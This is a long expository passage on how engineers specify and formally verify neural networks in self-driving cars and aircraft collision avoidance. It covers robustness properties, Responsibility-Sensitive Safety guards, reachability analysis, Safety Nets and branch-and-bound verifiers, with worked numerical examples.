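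All of these design rules deal with positions, speeds and labels, and engineers can easily write requirements in those terms. For example, "Keep an object's past positions when its label changes" doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. Following that rule might also have been enough to prevent the crash. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking a little over two seconds before it would hit something. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had labelled the woman a bicycle and expected her to travel along the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly, the car could still have stopped, even with the wrong label.

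Uber later changed the software so that it keeps the tracking history, no longer suppresses braking, and brakes as hard as its limits allow to make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Both the labels and the rules had improved by then, so the simulation can't show which improvement would have saved her.

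The NTSB found that the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, that the company rarely checked on its operators, and that an inadequate safety culture was behind both. It did not treat the crash as mainly a software problem, so it would be wrong to cite Tempe as a death caused by the lack of a formal specification. But the relabelling would have mattered much less if the system had included a rule that anyone could have written, so it is worth specifying the part of the system that people can specify, even while the rest has no specification.

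### Small changes to labelled images

The most common substitute for a specification of perception is the robustness property, like the one for the photograph of a stop sign. In symbols, the network must give the label of the original image x₀ to every image x with

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Mathematicians call the set of all such images a ball. The person who labelled x₀ vouches for the centre of the ball, and whoever chose ε vouches for the rest.

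The ε-ball around a training image is too small to contain the new images a network must classify. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit and found that even the closest pairs were well over 0.05 apart, the largest ε in the 2021 edition of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Proofs at that ε around every training image would therefore have covered none of the test images. A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because images the network misclassifies can lie closer to a training image than genuine examples of the same digit do. One training image of a 1 had a misclassified neighbour at a distance of 0.2, while a genuine 1 from the test set lay much further from its nearest training image. On a road, fog or nightfall changes almost every pixel by more than any usable ε, and even a slight turn of the camera changes the pixels along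 the edges of every object by that much.

The same ball is also too large. A person in dark clothes at night may differ from the road behind by less than 0.05 in every pixel. The ball around that image includes an image of the road without the person, and the robustness property requires the network to answer "pedestrian" for both. The ball also includes patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce. A counterexample among these refutes the property, but it may not be a fault that could matter in traffic.

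Seshia asks whether a given change to the pixels can occur in practice, and how it would affect the whole system. He proposes varying the scene instead. If s and s′ describe two similar scenes and R is a renderer, a program that turns a description into an image, then the network's outputs for R(s) and R(s′) should be similar. This "semantic robustness" is a more sensible way to define which images count as similar, since moving a parked car by ten centimetres is a small change to the scene but a large one to the pixels. However, it also requires trusting the renderer.

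Robustness is one of several partial specifications, which constrain a network without defining the whole task. Seshia also lists monotonicity (raising a certain input must never lower a certain output) and invariance under geometric transformations. For example, engineers could require a pedestrian detector to produce mirrored boxes when given a mirrored image. People can read and debate such rules, which they cannot do with ten million weights. But a detector that never reports anyone would satisfy both the mirror rule and robustness. Partial specifications can expose faults, but together they require a detector to find pedestrians only if at least one relies on labelled images or a description of the street.

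### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues looked for a better-shaped region than the ball and used the network's own activations to define it. For any input, each ReLU unit is either active (its output is positive) or inactive. They ran all training images of one digit through a network and listed the units that were active for at least a fraction δ of the images and those that were inactive for at least that fraction. The two lists form an activation pattern. The region contains every input that matches this pattern, however far its pixels are from those of any training image. A verifier can then try to prove that the network gives the right label throughout the region.

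For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the proof succeeded for every possible input that matches the pattern. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%) and none of any other digit. Geng and colleagues cautiously call it a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. With the same δ, the patterns for other digits matched a smaller share of their test images, down to 71% for the digit 8, and also matched a few images of wrong digits.

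Choosing δ involves a trade-off. At δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 covered 1,124 of the test images, but it listed so few units that the researchers could construct inputs matching the patterns of two different digits at once. At δ = 0.9, it listed many more units but covered only 126 images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, no usable pattern existed at δ = 1. There, the researchers combined stricter patterns with balls of pixel changes. This let them verify larger balls than before, though not for every image they tried.

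The drawback is that the specification comes from the network being verified. A proof of this kind shows that inputs which the network represents internally like a 1 also receive the label 1. Suppose a pedestrian detector represents a man in a reflective raincoat the way it represents a road sign. His image won't match the pedestrian pattern, so the specification doesn't apply to it, and the proof succeeds even though the detector misses him. The only external check on the pattern is to measure what share of labelled test images match it, which is ordinary testing. The pattern is also specific to one set of weights, so developers have to extract a new one after each retraining.

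### A second network as the specification

If the examined network should not set its own standard, another network might. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network f that turns camera images into driving commands, and the requirement that the car slow down when a stop sign appears. They train a second network g only to detect stop signs, and write the requirement as

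g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

The network g supplies the missing definition of a stop sign. Because g is itself fixed arithmetic, a verifier can analyze both networks together and search for an image on which they conflict.

Xie and colleagues shrank photographs of German traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels. The examined networks had three layers of 12 units each between input and output, and the specification networks had three layers of five. For ten kinds of sign, the verifier proved that whenever the specification network detected the sign, the examined network named it correctly. On handwritten digits, the same property failed in every case that the verifier could decide within its time limit. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains the success with the signs. Although these networks are far smaller than any in a car, the experiments showed that existing verifiers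 can handle such properties at all, which was the researchers' goal.

If the specification network g always output "no", every perception network f would pass, because the requirement would never apply. A more realistic g may still miss some stop signs, and the proof won't cover those signs or show that they were left out. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign and f does not, the verifier will wrongly report an error in f, and a person will have to look at the image and decide which network is right.

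Xie and colleagues suggest that developers train g on different data and preferably with a different design, that companies share such networks in public collections, or that regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV supply them. A regulator's network would at least give all manufacturers the same standard. But the regulator would have to show that its network recognises stop signs, and it has no better way to do so than the manufacturer had. A second network can offer independence, and its value depends on how rarely both networks fail on the same image.

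*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes a variant that needs less computation. The researchers applied it to an Audi network that computes the next point a car should steer towards, as a standby for the main system. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". To express "the road bends right", they trained a small classifier on the values in one of the network's last layers instead of on the image. The verifier then had to analyse only the layers after that one, not the millions of pixels in the image.

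The proof still depended on which values could occur in that layer. The researchers recorded the range of values that the training images produced and assumed that real images would stay inside it. While the car was driving, a monitor would have to check this assumption and raise a warning when a value fell outside the range. Under this assumption, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, which is the more likely mistake, and they suspected that the network itself was the reason.

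The proof also assumes that the small classifier is right about every image, including those that nobody has seen. The researchers acknowledge that without this assumption, the proof doesn't cover bends that the classifier fails to recognise, and only a statistical guarantee remains. For some properties, they couldn't train a usable classifier. The one for "there is traffic in the adjacent lane" did hardly better than chance, probably because the network had already discarded that information by its last layers. The training data came from a single stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, which further limits the conclusions.

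### Trusted older programs

Some networks replace programs that people have used and trusted for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the old programs to write specifications for the new networks. It covers two tasks for which several hand-written methods exist: choosing the picture quality for the next few seconds of a streamed video, and controlling how fast a computer sends data.

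Their tool, SpecTRA, collects records of what the older programs did and looks for regions of the input space where no program chose certain outputs. It groups similar cases into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every input, and allows the network any output that at least one of the older programs chose in that box. The resulting specifications have the standard form of a set X and a set Y, and people can read them. Chaudhary and colleagues used them to find previously unknown weaknesses in well-known networks.

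They also call the specifications guidance rather than strict requirements, because developers introduced the networks to do better than the old programs, and a network that does better will sometimes depart from the specifications. The specifications are based on the old programs' service record, so they can inherit faults that nobody noticed in those programs.

A driving planner could have a reference program of this kind, since hand-written planners exist, but a pedestrian detector has none of comparable quality. Chaudhary and colleagues compare the role of their reference programs to that of human perception in image classification. The trusted reference for perception is therefore a person looking at pictures, and collecting that person's answers produces a set of labelled images.

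### Simulated streets

A simulator goes in the opposite direction from a perception network. It starts with a description of a street, including the positions of the pedestrians, and produces an image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to supply the missing set X. If S is the set of all descriptions that the simulator g accepts, and f is the network, they require that

for every s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds

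where Φ is the property to prove, for instance that f reports every pedestrian listed in s. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the simulator contains a procedure for drawing one. The proof would cover every image that the simulator can ever generate, whereas testing covers only the images that someone has generated.

In the strictest version, the perception network has to recover the whole description from the image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues relax this by letting the recovered description differ from s by at most ε. But if a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the simulator produces the same image wherever she stands behind it. The network gives a single answer for all those positions, and it can be within ε of two of them only if they are no more than 2ε apart. No network can satisfy the requirement unless the requirement excludes hidden people, so someone has to decide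 how much of a person must be visible before the network has to report her. A simulator can measure the visible share exactly, so developers could write this part of the specification today if they agreed on a threshold.

So far this is mostly a framework. The worked example in *CAMUS* uses small black-and-white images in which white pixels are obstacles, and the network must give a warning if any appear in the lower half. At 9 by 9 pixels there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ such images, too many to test one by one. But the rule "at least one white pixel in the lower half" is a complete specification in pixels, so the example avoids the difficulty that the framework is meant to solve. Girard-Satabin and colleagues report a successful proof in their abstract but defer the experimental results to a later version of the paper. They also leave for later how to translate a simulator into the logical formulas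 that verifiers accept. This is a serious gap because a realistic simulator is a large program, and the verifier would have to analyze it together with the network.

Even a complete proof would only show that the network meets its specification for simulated streets. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the simulated images must be realistic and varied enough for the network to work on real ones. To show this, developers have to compare simulated images with photographs, but they have no complete description of the photographs a real camera might take. The simulator doesn't remove this problem, but engineers can at least inspect the simulator, add to it and argue about what it lacks.

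### Starting from the goal of the whole vehicle

Seshia recommends not beginning with the network at all. In his example, an automatic braking system uses a neural network to detect obstacles, and the specification is

G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ)

The letter G means "at all times", so the formula requires the distance between the car and any object around it to stay above Δ. The car and the object are things in a model of the road, with positions in metres. The formula doesn't mention the network's inputs or outputs, or describe what the car or object looks like.

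Engineers can derive a requirement for the detector from such a goal. The car in the earlier braking example needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If the detector takes up to half a second to report an obstacle, the car can travel another 7.5 metres before it starts braking. The detector must therefore pick up a stationary obstacle in the lane from at least 26.25 metres away. Developers can use requirements like this to judge which errors matter. At this speed, missing a parked car at 60 metres is harmless if the detector finds it at 40.

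Seshia and two colleagues used the same idea to search for dangerous errors. They simulated a braking system that relied on Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. They first replaced the classifier with a simple abstract function to learn when a wrong answer would lead to a collision, then looked for images that the classifier got wrong in those conditions. Some of the misclassifications were harmless, but another was a real hazard. A search for pixel changes around single images would not have distinguished between them. However, the method can only find failures and cannot prove that there are none.

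A proof would also need a statement of how the detector behaves on every image the camera could deliver while the car approaches the obstacle, which again requires the set X that nobody can write down. It would also need a model of everything around the car, and the people who write that model would have to vouch that it is complete. Seshia and colleagues have developed Scenic, a programming language in which engineers describe families of scenes, such as those with a badly parked car, and assign probabilities to the details. Anyone reading such a description can notice that it leaves out a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, but no procedure can establish that nothing is missing.

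The goal in the formula also needs more work, because no car can keep its distance from every object at all times. Another driver can run into it while it waits at a red light. A specification that a vehicle can meet has to state which collisions the vehicle must prevent and what it may assume about other road users. Traffic law already has rules for this.

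## Can rules for driving, enforced by a guard, replace a specification of the network?

When one car runs into the back of another, courts usually blame the driver behind for keeping too little distance. This rule concerns only positions and speeds, so people can state and apply it without defining a car in pixels. If engineers can write such rules as mathematics and add a component that enforces them whatever the neural network planning the driving proposes, that network may not need its own specification.

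The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced it. RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes a collision, though the car may still be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is not to drive. The model interprets tort law's duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It turns five everyday rules into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and prevent any crash you can prevent without causing another.

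### A following distance with a proof

The simplest case is two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

Here vr is the speed of the rear car and vf the speed of the front car. The rear car may take up to ρ seconds to respond when the front car brakes, and a is the hardest it may accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at bmin or harder, while bmax is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If the result is negative, d is zero.

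The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at bmax while the rear car first speeds up for ρ seconds and then brakes only at bmin. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s², then

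d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough. Because bmin is smaller than bmax, once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a for up to ρ seconds, and must then brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than bmax and doesn't reverse. With several cars nearby, the rear car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the argument for motion along the lane with KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving machines, and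 extended the guarantee to executable code.

The theorem holds for many choices of these parameters, but the safe gap varies widely with them.

| Parameters at 20 m/s | Safe gap d |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| Rear car commits to harder braking (bmin = 6 m/s²) | 36.3 m |
| Rear car responds faster (ρ = 0.3 s) | 34.1 m |
| Front car may brake harder (bmax = 10 m/s²) | 61.5 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 81.5 m |

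The gap of 36.3 m is close to what a German rule of thumb gives, which is half the speedometer reading in metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions this rule. If every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the safe gap, a lane would carry about 1,180 cars an hour with a gap of 56.5 m and about 1,760 with a gap of 36.3 m. But the shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², which it may not manage on a wet road. The proof doesn't determine which gap to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values.

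The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has settled part of this question in its standard IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard contains a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable movements of other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, in an initial set of scenarios. Choosing numerical values for these assumptions is a separate step, for which IEEE (2024) offers methods in a recommended practice, IEEE 3321. One developer could presumably assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and both could defend their choice. According to the IEEE working group (*WG*) page, following the recommended practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

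### One traffic rule, translated in full

Drivers have many duties besides keeping their distance, and researchers often translate these into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The G ("at all times") in Seshia's braking formula comes from this notation.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated several German rules for roads with separate carriageways. One of them allows drivers to overtake only on the left, with exceptions for certain lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas. With their symbols written out as words, it becomes

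G ( ¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway) ⇒ ¬( behind ∧ next (behind U right U in-front) ) )

The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and U means "until". The part before the arrow limits the rule to times when the car is in neither a diverging lane nor an acceleration lane, traffic is not dense, and the car is outside built-up areas or on a motorway. The part after the arrow forbids a sequence of positions in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. Without the brackets around "¬built-up ∨ motorway", the rule would apply everywhere on a motorway, including acceleration lanes, where German law lets cars go faster than the traffic on their left.

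Writing the rules in logic was easier than defining their terms, because the law leaves some of them undefined. The law doesn't define overtaking, so Esterle and colleagues relied on a court decision that passing another vehicle is enough. It also gives no number for dense traffic, so they chose eight or more other road users within 20 metres. Another rule requires a "substantially higher" speed when overtaking. Courts had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and the researchers used the same figure for cars because they had no other. They also found two rules that conflict. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles from it merge in turn. The law doesn't make either rule an exception to the other.

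The researchers then applied their formulas to recordings of human drivers. About 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% in the Chinese ones, drivers were closer to the car in front than the formal rule allows. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. We can't tell from the recordings alone whether these drivers often broke the law or the formulas are stricter than the law.

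Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which can order events but can't time them, so it has no natural way to express "stop for at least three seconds". Metric temporal logic can express such rules, and *TR2MTL* (2024) describes how to translate traffic rules into it with a large language model. Researchers had already manually translated selected rules for intersections, motorways, overtaking and safe distances. Manas and colleagues point out that most of this work covers only part of a traffic code, and warn that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions.

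### Words such as "reasonable"

German law forbids drivers from going so slowly "without good reason" that they impede traffic. Lawmakers leave such phrases open so that courts can judge cases nobody foresaw. A court decides afterwards, knowing the facts of the case, but whoever writes a formula must set its threshold in advance. A list of good reasons would be incomplete, just as a list of possible streets would be, because someone would always find another.

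Manas and colleagues describe two ways to obtain thresholds. Some researchers work with lawyers and take the numbers from court decisions. Others take them from human driving, for example by analysing hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car can drift sideways before it disturbs nearby traffic. Courts also consider what drivers normally do, which makes this second method less arbitrary. But it copies drivers' habits, which include following other cars too closely, according to Esterle and colleagues' formulas. One group allowed speeds up to 5% over the limit because police rarely enforce the exact figure.

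According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Choosing the parameters of RSS therefore takes a judgement that mathematics can't supply. Because they are written down, a regulator who considers bmax = 8 m/s² too optimistic can object to that number.

### When rules conflict

Rules can conflict even if each has an exact formula. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid a child. Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance. As Manas and colleagues describe them, ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians come first, then traffic law, then customs such as the etiquette of merging. In a strict ranking, the planner compares possible paths by the highest rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. The car therefore crosses the line if the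 oncoming lane is empty, and the ranking can be used afterwards to explain why.

Ranking works less well when a lower-ranked rule should take priority. If a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line, waiting behind it violates only a low-ranking rule about making progress, while driving around it violates traffic law. A strictly ranked planner would wait until someone towed the van away. Manas and Paschke handle such cases by attaching exceptions to rules, so that a car may cross a solid line with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. The car then relies on perception again, to distinguish a stalled van from one waiting at a red light.

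### What a guard can guarantee

A trained planner might violate any of these rules, and proving that it never does is very hard. A guard is a simpler, separately checked component that overrides the planner when the planner's output would break a rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains how to build one from RSS using an older design, the simplex architecture. A complex planner drives most of the time. A decision module keeps checking whether the current situation meets the RSS safety condition, and if the condition is about to fail, it hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. Once the situation is safe again, the planner can take back control.

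The corresponding theorem is short. If at every moment either the safety condition of some rule holds, or the car is carrying out a proper response that began while its condition held, then no collision occurs. The planner doesn't appear in the theorem, so it can be a network of any size and design, and engineers can retrain it without redoing the proof. The guarantee has four main assumptions:

- Other road users stay within the limits assumed for them, such as bmax.
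- One of the rules covers the situation. Each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo expects the number of scenarios to be huge. Where no rule applies, the planner drives without a guard.
- The car's brakes and steering perform as the calculation requires.
- The positions and speeds that the guard receives are correct.

Hasuo considers even an incomplete set of rules worthwhile because it protects the car in the scenarios it covers, and once a rule has been proved, the proof remains valid.

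Developers describe similar combinations in their own documents. In Mobileye's design, the planner can learn to rate manoeuvres such as "overtake the car on the left", and RSS limits what it may do. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to a preventive braking system for human drivers, calls the model a "safety seal" for a self-driving car's decisions. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". Learned components propose and rank possible paths, and the software must also follow fixed rules that the company calls invariants. NVIDIA describes the driver-assistance system it developed for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two parallel systems, an end-to-end network that does most of the driving and a conventional system that acts as a safety check. The second system is necessary because an end-to-end network outputs a path but not the distances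 a guard needs for its checks.

### Computing where everyone could go

RSS needs a new formula for each scenario. Reachability analysis replaces these formulas with a calculation that the car repeats as it drives. The guard calculates everywhere each nearby vehicle could be over the next few moments, and rejects the planned path if the car could be in the same place as one of them at the same time.

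These areas grow quickly. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s² could travel 16 to 21 metres in one second, 24 to 44 in two, and 25 to 69 in three. These figures do not allow for steering. Researchers therefore predict only a short time ahead and leave out some of what other drivers could do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes RSS and related methods as guaranteeing that a car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. Some of these methods exclude movements for which only the other driver would be to blame.

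*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that calculating the exact areas that vehicles could reach takes too long in complex traffic. Faster methods use simpler, somewhat oversized shapes, which overestimate the danger and sometimes leave the car with no permitted path. Fan and colleagues trained a neural network to calculate the areas faster without making them much larger. But a trained network can also return an area that is too small, and a guard that relies on it may then approve a path that leads to a collision. Engineers would therefore have to verify this network, even though they added the guard to avoid verifying a neural network.

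### The Safety Net

Aviation researchers have built a safeguard around collision-avoidance networks that compress tables of precomputed advice. The tables give the correct output for every input the researchers consider. Even a heavily reduced table for the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. The networks need far less memory, but they get some entries wrong.

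To handle the errors, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks on two simplified, open-source systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending, and compared the networks with the original tables at every grid point. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the right answer in a small correction table. In operation, the system looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

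For turning, the networks were right at 99.65% of about 2.2 million points, and the combined system needs 4.76 MiB. For climbing and descending, they were right at 97.77% of about 36.5 million points, which leaves so many errors that the correction table takes up nearly all of that system's 223 MiB. A worse network makes the correction table longer, but the combined system still gives the same advice as the original table at every grid point.

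The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point, and Christensen and colleagues leave the continuous space between points for later work. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 covered continuous regions, but for a much narrower range of situations. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that at a comparable resolution, each network in the full version would have to cover about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 here.

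This method doesn't work for camera images, because it needs the right answer for every possible input. A Safety Net for a pedestrian detector would be a list of every image the detector gets wrong.

### What the guard cannot see

On the road, guards usually get the positions and speeds of other road users from perception, which depends on networks that nobody has specified. If perception misses a pedestrian, the guard has no distance to check. The theorem remains true, but it covers only the objects that perception detects, and nobody has proved that perception detects them all. This dependence on perception is the main objection to the approach, and Hasuo lists perception errors among the problems that still need work.

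A guard can allow for errors of limited size. Suppose perception may misjudge the distance to the car ahead by up to 3 m and its speed by up to 1 m/s. In the 20 m/s example, the guard must then use 19 m/s as the front car's speed, which raises the safe gap from 56.5 to 58.9 m. It must also add the 3 m, so it should intervene whenever the measured gap is below about 62 m. The proof still holds, but the threshold is 5.4 m larger than it would be with perfect perception.

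A post-processor, a small program that runs after the detector, can do the same for the boxes around detected objects. If the detector never misplaces an edge by more than half a metre, moving every edge outwards by half a metre guarantees that the box contains the object. The enlarged boxes leave less free space on narrow streets, so the car may stop in front of gaps it could safely pass through.

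Both corrections depend on an error bound that developers can only estimate from labelled test data, and the error on a rare image may exceed it. Neither correction helps with an object that the detector has missed, since there is no box to enlarge. Still, the guard requires much less of the network than understanding the whole street. In this example, the network has to report any vehicle ahead in the lane from at least 62 m away, with errors of no more than 3 m and 1 m/s. Engineers can measure how often it succeeds, even though they can't define a vehicle in pixels.

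Mobileye's answer to missed objects is redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect any object. They aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. This claim assumes that the systems fail independently. If each system misses something important about once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a billion hours. But if the second system fails for the same reason in one of every hundred cases where the first fails, both will fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, over 300 times as often.

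Different sensors make shared failures less likely. Low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects radar. But if engineers train both sensors' networks on data from the same streets, both training sets may lack examples of the same unusual object. Developers would have to observe hundreds of failures to show that fewer than one in a hundred is shared, and good systems rarely fail.

A guard can also work without a perception network. Lidar measures distances directly, so a conventional program can check whether anything solid lies in the car's path without classifying it. In Tempe, the software kept changing the woman's label but tracked her until the crash, so a guard that ignored labels would still have had her position. However, lidar also returns points from steam, spray and drifting plastic bags. A guard that never ignores such points will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

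### The cost of needless braking

Even a very low rate of false alarms can make a fleet brake needlessly many times a day. If a guard checks the road ten times a second and one check in a million produces a false alarm, a car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day would do so about 360 times a day.

Needless braking is also dangerous. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of 28.3 m to avoid a collision, so a driver 20 m behind will hit the car. If the car brakes at only 4 m/s², 6 m is enough. RSS would blame the driver behind in either case, but the people in both cars could still be hurt.

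This is one reason to base the proper response on moderate braking, but moderate braking requires longer gaps. In the earlier example, the safe gap was 56.5 m with bmin = 4 m/s² and 36.3 m with 6 m/s². In dense traffic, other drivers will often move into a gap of 56.5 m, and the guard has to slow the car each time.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree before the guard brakes, but then the guard fails to act if either sensor misses the object. Mobileye's two systems are each assumed to miss once in 32,000 hours. At that rate, a guard that brakes when either system reports an obstacle would fail about once in a billion hours, while one that requires both to report it would fail about once in 16,000 hours.

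## How do neural-network verifiers work, and where do they stop?

A guard can check only the objects that perception reports, so engineers also want proofs about the perception network. When someone does manage to write down a property, whether a verifier can prove it depends on the arithmetic inside the network. This is easiest to see in a network small enough to verify by hand.

### A proof by hand

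The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property to prove is that f never falls below −0.1.

Bound propagation pushes the whole range of inputs through the network, one operation at a time. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value. Here x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and the ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU turns this into 0 to 1. This gives f a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1. The bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it combines a sum of 0, which requires x1 = 0, with a difference of 1, which requires x1 = 1.

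Linear relaxation gives a better bound because it remembers how each value depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. The first ReLU needs no approximation, since its input is never negative and its output is therefore exactly x1 + x2. The second has an input z = x1 − x2 that can have either sign. Its graph runs flat from z = −1 to 0 and then rises to 1, and it never goes above the straight line (z + 1)/2 that joins its two ends. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives

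f ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of −0.5 when both inputs are 0. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the general rule in *When to Trust AI*. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. Some tools search for the values of α that give the tightest bounds. The example needs no lower line because it subtracts the second ReLU.

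The bound of −0.5 is still below −0.1, so the verifier checks the point where it occurs, x1 = x2 = 0. The network returns 0 there, which satisfies the property. This is a false alarm caused by the relaxation, whose line is 0.5 above the true output of the ReLU at this point.

The remedy is to split the problem into two cases, according to the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU passes its input unchanged, so f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
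- If x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU outputs 0, so f = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

This proves that f is never negative, which is more than the property requires. Combining bounding and splitting is called branch-and-bound. If the property had been f ≥ 0.1, the point (0, 0) would have been a counterexample. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample first, by changing an input step by step in the direction that moves the output closer to violating the property.

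### Why the number of cases grows

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be positive for some points in the set X and negative for others. The example has one undecided unit and therefore two cases. Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units can produce over a billion cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rarely have to check them all. If the bounds prove the property for a case after five splits, the verifier can skip the smaller cases within it.

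The order in which a tool works through the cases also affects its speed. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates this from how badly the bounds fail in each case and how many splits it has already made to get there. On 690 problems with small images, the tool was up to 80 times as fast as existing methods. The gain was greatest for properties that turned out to be false, because proving a true property requires ruling out a counterexample in every case, whatever the order.

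The difficulty depends less on the size of the network than on how many units are undecided. In the example, ReLU(x1 + x2) could be replaced with

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 1

The network would still compute the same function, but it would have two more undecided units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites networks in a similar way to create harder test problems for verifiers. Shrinking X makes the problem easier. If x1 stays between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.2, x1 − x2 is always positive, so linear relaxation needs no split.

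A verifier can also split the inputs into smaller boxes, which works for networks with a few inputs but not for those that take camera images. If it cuts the square of possible inputs into 100 squares with sides of 0.1, interval arithmetic alone proves f ≥ −0.1 on each of them. With five inputs, ten slices each would make 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. For an image of 921,600 numbers, cutting each range in half just once would make 2^921,600 boxes.

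### What NP-completeness does and doesn't imply

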